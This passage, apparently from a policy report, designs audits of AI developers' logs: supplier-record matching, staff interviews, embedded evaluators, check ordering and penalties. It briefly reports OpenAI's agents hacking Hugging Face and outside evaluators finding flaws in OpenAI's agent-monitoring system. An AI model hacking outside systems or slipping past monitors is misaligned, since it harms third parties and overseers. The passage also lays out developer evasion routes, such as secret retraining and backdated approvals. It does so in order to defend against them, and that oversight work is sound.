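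Executives also often missed the SEC's deadline at first. They filed only 66% of grants on time in the last months of 2002, but 87% in 2005. Grants filed late were manipulated almost as often as grants had been before the rule, so a deadline that a company can ignore will do little to stop manipulation. A logging rule should treat a release as unapproved until the approval reaches the outside log.

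Even a two-day filing deadline can leave room for backdating. Developer A could release a model on Monday, finish testing on Tuesday morning, sign an approval dated Sunday and file it that afternoon. The filing would meet the deadline despite its false date. Heron and Lie recommended requiring companies to report stock option grants on the grant date or the next day, and the Congressional Research Service's *CRS Reports on Stock Options Backdating* lists same-day filing and scheduled grants as possible policies.

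Safety approvals can have a stricter deadline, because sending a hash takes seconds. The outside log should receive the approval's hash before the serving system loads the model. A developer that misses this deadline can't hide it by backdating the approval, because the arrival and loading times are both already fixed. The drafter should allow for failures of the outside log, but only if the log's operator records them, not the developer.

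Companies can also hold release decisions at a regular weekly meeting, much as UnitedHealth and Brooks told the Journal they would move to regular grant dates. An approval from any other day would then need an explanation. The explanation would often be an urgent safety fix, so the auditor should check how often the company decides on releases outside the schedule and whether those releases also had late tests.

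None of these methods will catch an approver who signs on time without reading the evidence, because the dates will look the same as they would after a careful review. A developer that knows auditors look for late approvals may press its approvers to sign faster.

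## Using records and witnesses outside the developer's control

Some evasions leave no evidence in the developer's own records. If staff train a model on machines rented in another company's name and agree on the plan by text message, the log, the job scheduler and the approval dates can all look normal. An auditor can still question the provider that rented out the machines and the people who received the texts.

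### Who else records the same events

| Record keeper | What it usually records | What its records can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Account holder, number and type of chips, hours, data sent out | What the chips were computing |
| Chip seller | Serial numbers, buyer, delivery address, warranty repairs | Where the chips went after delivery |
| Electricity supplier | Energy used at each meter, often hour by hour | Which machines used it |
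| Data vendor | Licences, delivery dates, lists of files | Which models trained on the files |
| Outside tester | Dates of access, model version, every result | Tests the developer ran alone |
| Landlord | Tenant's name, floor space, power capacity | What the tenant does there |

A developer could edit an invoice before handing it over, so the rule should make developers authorise their suppliers to send records straight to the auditor. The auditor also needs its own list of the developer's suppliers, which it can start building from bank payments and delivery records. It can then ask the large cloud companies whether the developer, or any related company on the developer's quarterly list, has an account with them.

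The matching should go in both directions, as in a financial audit. A supplier's record with no log entry may point to unlogged work, while a log entry with no supplier's record may point to an invented run, an outside test that never happened, or a site missing from the chip inventory.

### Matching one invoice

In this invented example, a cloud company bills Developer A for 4,000 accelerators from day 11 to day 40, which comes to 4,000 × 24 × 30 = 2.88 million chip-hours. The auditor compares the invoice with the log:

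| Days | Chip-hours billed | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| 11–22 | 1,152,000 | Run 112 in the log |
| 23–24 | 192,000 | No run, but the cloud company later refunded these days for repairs |
| 25–34 | 960,000 | Run 118 in the log |
| 35–40 | 576,000 | No entry |

Developer A might say that the machines were idle for the last six days, which is plausible because cloud customers often pay for reserved chips whether or not they use them. The cloud company's power readings can test this. Suppose the readings show that the chips were busy, and suppose also that 400 gigabytes left the account on day 40. The model in Developer A's training plan has 200 billion weights, which would take up 400 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The transfer could still be a data set of the same size, but Developer A now has to explain a job four times as large as the secret retraining in the earlier example.

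The auditor then starts from the log, which lists another run on 1,000 of the same company's accelerators from day 51 to day 55. The company has no record of Developer A using any machines that week. Free credits could explain a missing invoice but not missing usage records. The run may have used undeclared machines, or it may never have happened.

Small mismatches between a supplier's bills and the developer's log are normal, because the supplier may bill from the hour it hands over the machines and the log may start with the first job. Supplier records are also little help with a short job on chips the developer already owns, and the people who ran the job may be the only source.

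### Compliant archives and private phones

American stockbrokers have had a similar gap in their records. Mondaq's *Dance Like No One Is Watching* explains that Rule 17a-4(b)(4) requires brokers to keep all messages about their "business as such" for at least three years. A firm could archive all its company email and still break the rule, because staff also discussed business on their own phones, in texts and apps the archive didn't capture.

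The SEC brought its first case against a major bank over these "off-channel" messages in December 2021. JPMorgan's brokerage admitted the failures and agreed to pay $125 million (SEC, *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures*, 2021). According to *The J.P. Morgan Scandal and What It Means for the Future* (Arnston, 2022), staff at the SEC and the derivatives regulator discovered that employees had used personal devices and outside apps for almost three years. During that time, the SEC was asking the firm for documents in many other investigations. An SEC statement published by Markets Media says that the firm frequently didn't search employees' personal devices before answering. The agency received some evidence late and some not at all.

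Mondaq's *SEC Collects $390 Million In Latest Crackdown On 'Off-Channel' Communications* (2024) lists later settlements with 16 firms for $1.1 billion in September 2022, with more than 20 firms in 2023, and with 26 firms for $393 million in August 2024. The SEC's head of enforcement said many of the firms had suitable policies but failed to implement or monitor them.

A dispute over hiring another firm's staff exposed the gap at a smaller broker, Benjamin Edwards. The arbitrators penalised the broker for handing over only some of the text messages they had ordered it to produce. Mondaq reports that FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, reviewed the 2022 award and later fined the broker $750,000. The broker had banned business texts but had no procedure for checking whether staff obeyed.

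The SEC has since disowned its campaign. In its results for the 2025 financial year, the SEC (2026) counted 95 actions (each of which can name several firms) and $2.3 billion in penalties since the 2022 financial year. It said the cases had "identified no direct investor harm" and called them a misallocation of resources. Mondaq's *Securities Enforcement Under Chairman Atkins* (2026) describes a retreat from record-keeping sweeps. Overall enforcement has also declined. National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026) reports 348 actions of all kinds in the 2026 financial year, the lowest in more than three decades.

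A missing text doesn't in itself cost an investor money, as the agency says. But JPMorgan acknowledged that some of the evidence was permanently lost, so nobody can now say whether those messages would have revealed any harm. Drafters of logging rules can expect the same argument about missing log entries, and a later regulator may accept it.

A logging rule should cover work messages about runs, tests and approvals, whichever device or app staff use. To test compliance, the auditor can pick a few important decisions, such as a late decision to reduce the number of attempts in a hacking test, and read the messages that led up to them. If staff discussed other decisions at length on company systems but never mentioned one of these, the auditor should ask where they discussed it.

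### Which staff the law protects

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a problem, or from using contracts to prevent such reports. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

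SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices an unlogged run, or a clerk who pays a strange invoice, may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would protect them if they reported a suspected breach of the law to a government agency. SB 53 doesn't list journalists or private auditors as recipients of protected reports, so an employee can't rely on it when answering an outside auditor's questions.

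European law is broader. The EU AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the act, and the directive also protects people who work for contractors and suppliers and, in some circumstances, people who go public. New York and Illinois modelled their laws on California's, but a drafter should check whether each includes the employee protections. The simplest solution is for the logging rule itself to protect anyone, including a supplier's employee, who tells the auditor or regulator about a missing or false entry.

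Even protected witnesses may have little to report, because companies divide their work and each person may see too little of it to recognise a breach. One engineer may know that a job labelled "hardware check" was a training run, while another knows that the company changed the model it serves to customers. An auditor should therefore interview people from several teams about the same week and compare their accounts.

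Staff may also fear losing money, because much of their pay is often in shares they can't freely sell. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let the company cancel the vested shares of former employees who criticised it. OpenAI dropped those terms and said it had never used them. A drafter could offset some of this fear with rewards, which SB 53 doesn't offer. The SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 whistleblowers in the 2026 financial year, an average of about $2.4 million each, according to National Law Review. The SEC also received about 26,000 tips that year, so a potential whistleblower could not count on being paid.

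### What former OpenAI staff said in 2026

David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches and led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. He resigned in 2026 and explained why in an essay that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length. Robinson wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy to catch human error. As far as he knew, in three and a half years he had never met a colleague with experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

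In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Robinson doesn't accuse anyone of falsifying a safety report or an approval. His account is evidence about how carefully OpenAI managed risk, which is useful background for judging its tests but doesn't show whether the company kept its records honestly. Someone in his job could answer more specific questions, such as which results arrived after the first draft and who asked for changes. The rule should give the auditor a private exit interview with anyone who leaves such a post.

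Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI but was commenting personally, called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct". He said practices suited to the models of 2025 were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents.

Miles Brundage, another former OpenAI researcher, objected to releasing models with flaws the company already knows about when the only benefit is a faster release. An auditor can check this claim by comparing the known problems in each safety report with the conditions in the approval. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" disagreed with Brundage's wider criticism and called the policy of learning from gradual releases "a massive success".

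### Evaluators inside the company

An outsider who works in the developer's offices can read internal documents and question staff without waiting for somebody to resign. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, tried this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They examined the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* gives the terms:

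- Each organisation sent one researcher, and OpenAI had someone accompany them on site.
- They could see internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff.
- They worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.
- OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public received a broad summary on 22 October, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information.

The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, although they had been able to in some earlier work. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

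Other evaluators have worked under different terms. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Mowshowitz describes the terms Apollo Research agreed with OpenAI in November.

| Work | Access | Control over publication |
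|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Sol | Remote use of the model, including its raw reasoning | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post |
| Hugging Face investigation | Three people on site over six days | METR told readers that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions |
| METR and Redwood pilot | Two people on site during a three-week exercise | OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
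| Apollo's assessment | Six people for four months | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo's terms are the best model for a logging rule, because a reader can at least learn that something is missing and how much it matters. But they restrict the use of witnesses. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

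OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give evaluators the same access as employees, but according to Mowshowitz, the November agreements fall well short of that. Evaluators have no access to the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which an auditor of its log would want to know.

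Three safety researchers said the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. The company had recently fired them, reportedly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, they could make the researchers' former colleagues more cautious with the next evaluator.

### The deadline for hiring outside auditors

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created on 4 October to coordinate federal AI strategy. On 3 December, the task force and the companies agreed on the accord's first dates.

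According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company has until 31 December 2026 to set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a process for controls that stop its models from entering other systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and a committee of each company's board should have met to review compliance.

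A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no date for finishing an audit and no clear penalty for missing the deadline. The published commitments don't mention development logs, supplier records or interviews with staff. The commitments may become stricter, since the task force is considering mandatory incident reporting and has until about 1 February to send the president its recommendations.

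### Conflicts of interest and leaks

Computing suppliers may not be independent of the developer. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Each also sells computing to the company it invested in. Google also trains its own models in its own data centres. A supplier that owns part of a developer could lose money if an audit delays a release.

The auditor should compare records from suppliers with different interests, such as a cloud company and the electricity supplier for the same building. A cloud company that hid a paid rental of computing would also have to explain the income in its accounts. It could more easily hide computing it provided for free, so the rule should require suppliers to report usage even when they charge nothing.

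Auditors have conflicts of interest too. NPR reports that Accenture, whose staff are to work inside Anthropic as evaluators, also has a partnership to promote Anthropic's products to other companies. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but discloses that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Banning all such ties would leave very few qualified people, since the field has only a few dozen organisations. A regulator could instead choose the auditor and pay it from a fee on developers, so that a developer couldn't replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes.

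The Straits Times reports that AI companies worry evaluators could take their secrets to competitors. For supplier matching, the risk is small, because invoices and meter readings show how much computing a company buys but not how it trains a model. Evaluators who read internal code could do much more damage. Escorts and company devices reduce that risk, but they could also let the developer see which files an evaluator opens and whom they talk to. A regulator could instead supply the devices and keep them locked in the developer's building. The rule should also let staff speak to the evaluator without an escort in the room.

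## Choosing, ordering and enforcing the checks

A regulator with a small staff can't require every check at once. Some checks need only a few lines in the rule, while others need chips that nobody has built. In this table, "now" means existing tools are good enough to start the check, even if nobody has yet used them to audit an AI developer's log.

| Check | What must exist first | Who pays | Confidential material exposed | Ready? |
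|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control test for shared projects | A duty on partners to open their records | Developer and partners | Contracts, loans, options | Now |
| Outside deposits of the log's hash | An outside party that issues dated receipts | Developer, very little | None | Now |
| Chip-hour subtraction | A chip inventory made without the log | Developer and auditor | Capacity, customer use | Now, for large gaps |
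| Electricity check | Meters and measured power figures | Developer | Energy use by building | Now, with wide margins |
| Chip snapshots | New chip features, a directory of owners | Chip makers, developer, inspectors | Training transcripts, in a sealed facility | Research |
| Network taps and recomputation | Taps and a sealed facility | Developer and inspectors | Traffic data, in the same facility | Research |
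| Weight hashes from training to use | Hashing software in test and serving systems | Developer | Existence of internal models | Now |
| Training replay | Repeatable training or signed step records | Developer | Training data and code | Research at full scale |
| Outside comparison of the served model | A trusted copy of the approved weights | Auditor | The approved weights | Now |
| Committed plans and protocols | Numbered receipts, closing dates | Developer | Research plans | Now |
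| Desk review of tests | Full settings and transcripts | Auditor | Prompts, dangerous answers | Now |
| Independent repeats | Kept weights, unseen tasks | Developer for chips, regulator for testers | Weights, on site | Now |
| Approvals tied to evidence | Kept evidence files, outside timestamps | Developer | Safety reports | Now |
| Timing checks on approvals | Outside arrival dates | Auditor | Release dates | Now |
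| Supplier matching | Permission for suppliers to answer | Suppliers and auditor | Purchases | Now |
| Staff interviews | Legal protection for witnesses | Regulator | Anything staff know | Now |

A regulator can recover its costs from the companies, as in Illinois, where SB 315 requires each large developer to pay a share of what the state spends on running the act. Protecting secrets is harder, so a regulator without secure rooms should start with checks that reveal only hashes, dates and totals.

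### How much several checks catch together

Suppose three checks catch an evasion 40%, 50% and 30% of the time. (All the figures about Developer A in this section are invented.) If the checks are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21,

so together they catch it 79% of the time.

But suppose all three take their data from Developer A's job scheduler. The two weaker checks may find only what the best one finds, so the three together may do no better than 50%. If Developer A falsifies the scheduler's records, all three could fail every time.

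Checks with separate data can also fail together, because some evasions are hard for all of them to detect. Suppose half of all evasions are large secret runs, which the three checks catch 80%, 100% and 60% of the time, and the other half are short retraining jobs, which none of them catches. The checks' average detection rates are still 40%, 50% and 30%, but together they catch only the large runs, or 50% of all evasions. A regulator should therefore estimate detection rates separately for each evasion route.

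To find shared dependence, an auditor can work through these steps:

1. List everything each check relies on, including data, clocks, signing keys, software and staff.
2. Trace each item to whoever first recorded it. A report of idle time may look like separate evidence but come from the same scheduler.
3. Suppose that one item is false, and cross out every check that relies on it. Repeat this for each item.
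4. Have a second team plant small unlogged jobs, with the consent of one senior person at the developer, and see which checks find them.

If the check that catches 40% of planted jobs and the one that catches 50% are independent, about 30 of 100 planted jobs should get past both. If the number is closer to 50, the checks probably share a weakness.

### Closing one route makes the next one attractive

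Suppose Developer A wants to release a model on time although its tests are going badly. Backdating an approval would cost almost nothing. Weakening a test might take an engineer a few days, and running the full test ten times to log one good result would use 80,000 chip-hours, or $160,000 at $2 per chip-hour. If the rule stops only the backdating, Developer A can weaken the test instead, a shift criminologists call displacement.

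A company could secretly develop a model through a run of 11.5 million chip-hours, which would cost $23 million at $2 per chip-hour, or by retraining a copy of a logged checkpoint for 139,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $280,000. A stricter count of chip-hours would make the large run harder to hide but would have almost no effect on the retraining.

The regulator should therefore ask what a developer might want to achieve, then make the easiest way of achieving it harder. It should also look beyond the best-known product. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor finds the flagship model well controlled and misses a riskier one elsewhere in the company.

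### An order for a small budget

1. Define which companies and sites the log covers, and require outside deposits of its hash. Make developers keep weights, transcripts and code histories, and protect witnesses. The later checks depend on these rules, which cost little.
2. Require committed test protocols, and approvals tied to evidence that reach an outside log before release. These close the cheapest ways to make a released model look safe.
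3. Pay for independent repeats of a few important tests, including stronger ones, because a developer can still commit to a weak protocol.
4. Require weight hashes in every system that runs models, including those that only staff use.
5. Match supplier records and subtract chip-hours, starting with the largest gaps.
6. Fund trials of training replay, network taps and chip snapshots.

The main alternative would be to start with the computing checks. A regulator could reasonably want to find every model first, because the test protocols, repeats and approvals don't cover a model that is missing from the log.

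But the computing checks are expensive to do well, and at first they would find only very large runs. In the meantime, a developer could release a logged model after only a weak test. Rules on tests and approvals would affect every release from the first month. If the regulator mainly fears secret models inside companies, it should instead require weight hashes and supplier matching before the test protocols.

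### How much deception each audit level can withstand

The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues define can help a regulator avoid promising too much:

| Level | Main evidence | Deception it is meant to withstand | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months of testing, plus the company's own statements | Almost none; it finds glaring gaps | Any deliberate concealment |
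| 2, moderate | Months of interviews, sampled logs and repeated tests | Carelessness and selective reporting of good results | Undisclosed runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years of access to all models, with full accounts of computing | Most concealment, including large secret runs | Tampered monitoring, several parties colluding |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs throughout, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception by a well-funded company, even with fairly small secret runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

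The first four steps in the proposed order would support roughly a level 2 audit. An auditor could repeat a sample of tests and confirm which model customers were using, but could not rule out a secret run. Tamper-evident logging appears only at level 4. That level also requires several audit teams with no shared dependencies and experts who try to defeat the checks, so a company can't reach it by buying logging software alone.

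Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York have no such requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The developer and its auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the developer can still choose and pay the auditor, whereas level 3 requires someone else to pay.

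### Penalties for a company with $20 billion in revenue

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from evasion.

Suppose Developer A has revenue of $20 billion a year and would gain $40 million by skipping a test and releasing a model early. With a 79% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $51 million. At 50%, it would have to exceed $80 million.

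California's limit under SB 53 appears in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, and New York's under the RAISE Act in New York State Senate's *Section 1427*. Fines on providers of general-purpose models in Europe fall under European Commission's *Article 101*. For Developer A, the limits are:

| Law | First violation | Each later violation | First fine as a share of revenue |
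|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | 0.005% |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million | $3 million | 0.005% |
| Illinois's SB 315 | $1 million | $3 million | 0.005% |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | No separate limit | 3% |

The European limit is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

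No state's fine for a single violation would cancel Developer A's $40 million gain, even if detection were certain. Fines would reach $600 million only after 600 violations in California, or 201 in either of the other two states. New York's original limits were $10 million and $30 million, but Morrison Foerster reports that the state cut them to bring its law closer to California's.

The maximum European fine would outweigh the gain if the chance of detection were above 6.7%. But the Commission must make fines proportionate. If it imposed a tenth of the maximum, the chance of detection would have to be above 67%.

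The laws also punish different things. All three state laws penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own published safety framework. A promise to keep a complete log could therefore become enforceable if the developer included it in the framework, which gives a cautious company a reason to leave it out. The European article comes closer to penalising an incomplete log, because it lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request.

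Taking away the gain makes deterrence easier. If a developer that is caught loses its $40 million as well as paying the fine, the condition becomes

chance of detection × penalty > chance of escape × gain.

At 79% detection, a fine of $11 million would then be enough.

California is seeking something similar from OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. The state announced a formal investigation in August 2026 and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued in November, and the office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The attorney general wants a court to make the company give up any profits from those practices, according to Scripps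 News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*.

The suit relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, so a state may be able to seek much more than SB 53's $1 million penalty. The court has not decided the case, and OpenAI says it appears to be singled out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

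Holding back a release could also cost more than a state fine. Developer A takes in about $55 million a day. If the new model brought in a tenth of that, a 30-day delay would cost $164 million in revenue, though sales of an older model would offset some of the loss.

### Missing records, personal certification and leniency

If a failed test would cost Developer A $40 million and a missing record at most $1 million, losing the record is cheaper. The rule should therefore treat a missing record as a violation in itself and penalize it as severely as the worst result it could plausibly have contained. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason.

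Software sometimes drops records by accident, so the penalty for a first small gap should be low if the developer can explain it. One model for cases where the developer delays is Illinois, which can charge a large developer $1,000 for each day its disclosure statement is missing or contains uncorrected false information. That encourages quick repairs, but $365,000 a year would have little effect on Developer A.

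A logging rule could instead charge developers for each unexplained chip-hour. At $10 per chip-hour, the secret retraining would cost $1.4 million, and the whole residual of 14 million chip-hours would cost $140 million. Using an unlogged model should carry a separate penalty, because a dangerous model may need very little extra training.

Fining the company may not worry the manager who decided to evade the rule. After Enron, Congress required chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their companies' financial reports. SB 315 requires the lead auditor to sign the audit report, but doesn't require the developer's officers to certify anything comparable. A logging rule could require the chief executive and head of research to certify each quarter that they know of no unlogged run, checkpoint or test.

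Officers could give that signature without checking the facts, as some signers of mortgage affidavits did. They should therefore collect signed statements from each team and list the questions they asked. Illinois's ban on misleading safety statements exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Officers deserve similar protection, but the rule should specify which enquiries are reasonable, because otherwise their safest course would be to ask nothing.

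Leniency for self-reported gaps has to satisfy two conditions. Confessing must cost less than the expected penalty for staying silent, and evading the rule and then confessing must not be profitable:

gain from evasion < reduced penalty < chance of detection × full penalty.

If the gain is $40 million, the full penalty is $100 million and the chance of detection is 50%, the reduced penalty should be between $40 million and $50 million. An accidental gap brings no gain, so the penalty for it can be close to zero. To qualify for the reduced penalty, the developer should report the gap before the auditor chooses which records to examine, hand over any surviving weights and complete the missing tests.

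### The case against heavy logging

Heavy logging costs smaller companies a larger share of their revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Five million dollars is 0.025% of Developer A's revenue, but about 1% for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws.

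Logging can also take time from the people doing safety research. If 40 safety researchers each spent three hours a week on forms, the company would lose the work of three full-time staff. Researchers might also avoid a useful experiment because of the paperwork, or fill in the forms without thinking. Anthropic dropped its quarterly testing deadline for a similar reason.

The rules may also be wrong for next year's models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, favours mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Trust but Verify* also describes the danger of entrenching ineffective policies, but warns that waiting for better evidence could leave serious risks unaddressed.

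Much of the logging burden depends on who makes the entries. Software can record hashes, times, settings and chip-hours without interrupting a researcher, and small experiments need no advance plan. People would still have to write plans for large jobs and reasons for approvals, which are the entries most likely to become boilerplate. The drafter should require few of these written entries and have auditors read them.

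The regulator should also be able to remove requirements that don't help. From 2029, the Illinois agency that administers SB 315 must report each year and recommend any needed changes to the act. A logging rule could have a similar review that, by default, removes any required entry no auditor has used for two years. A check that finds no evasion may still be deterring it, so before dropping a check, the regulator should test whether it catches planted jobs.
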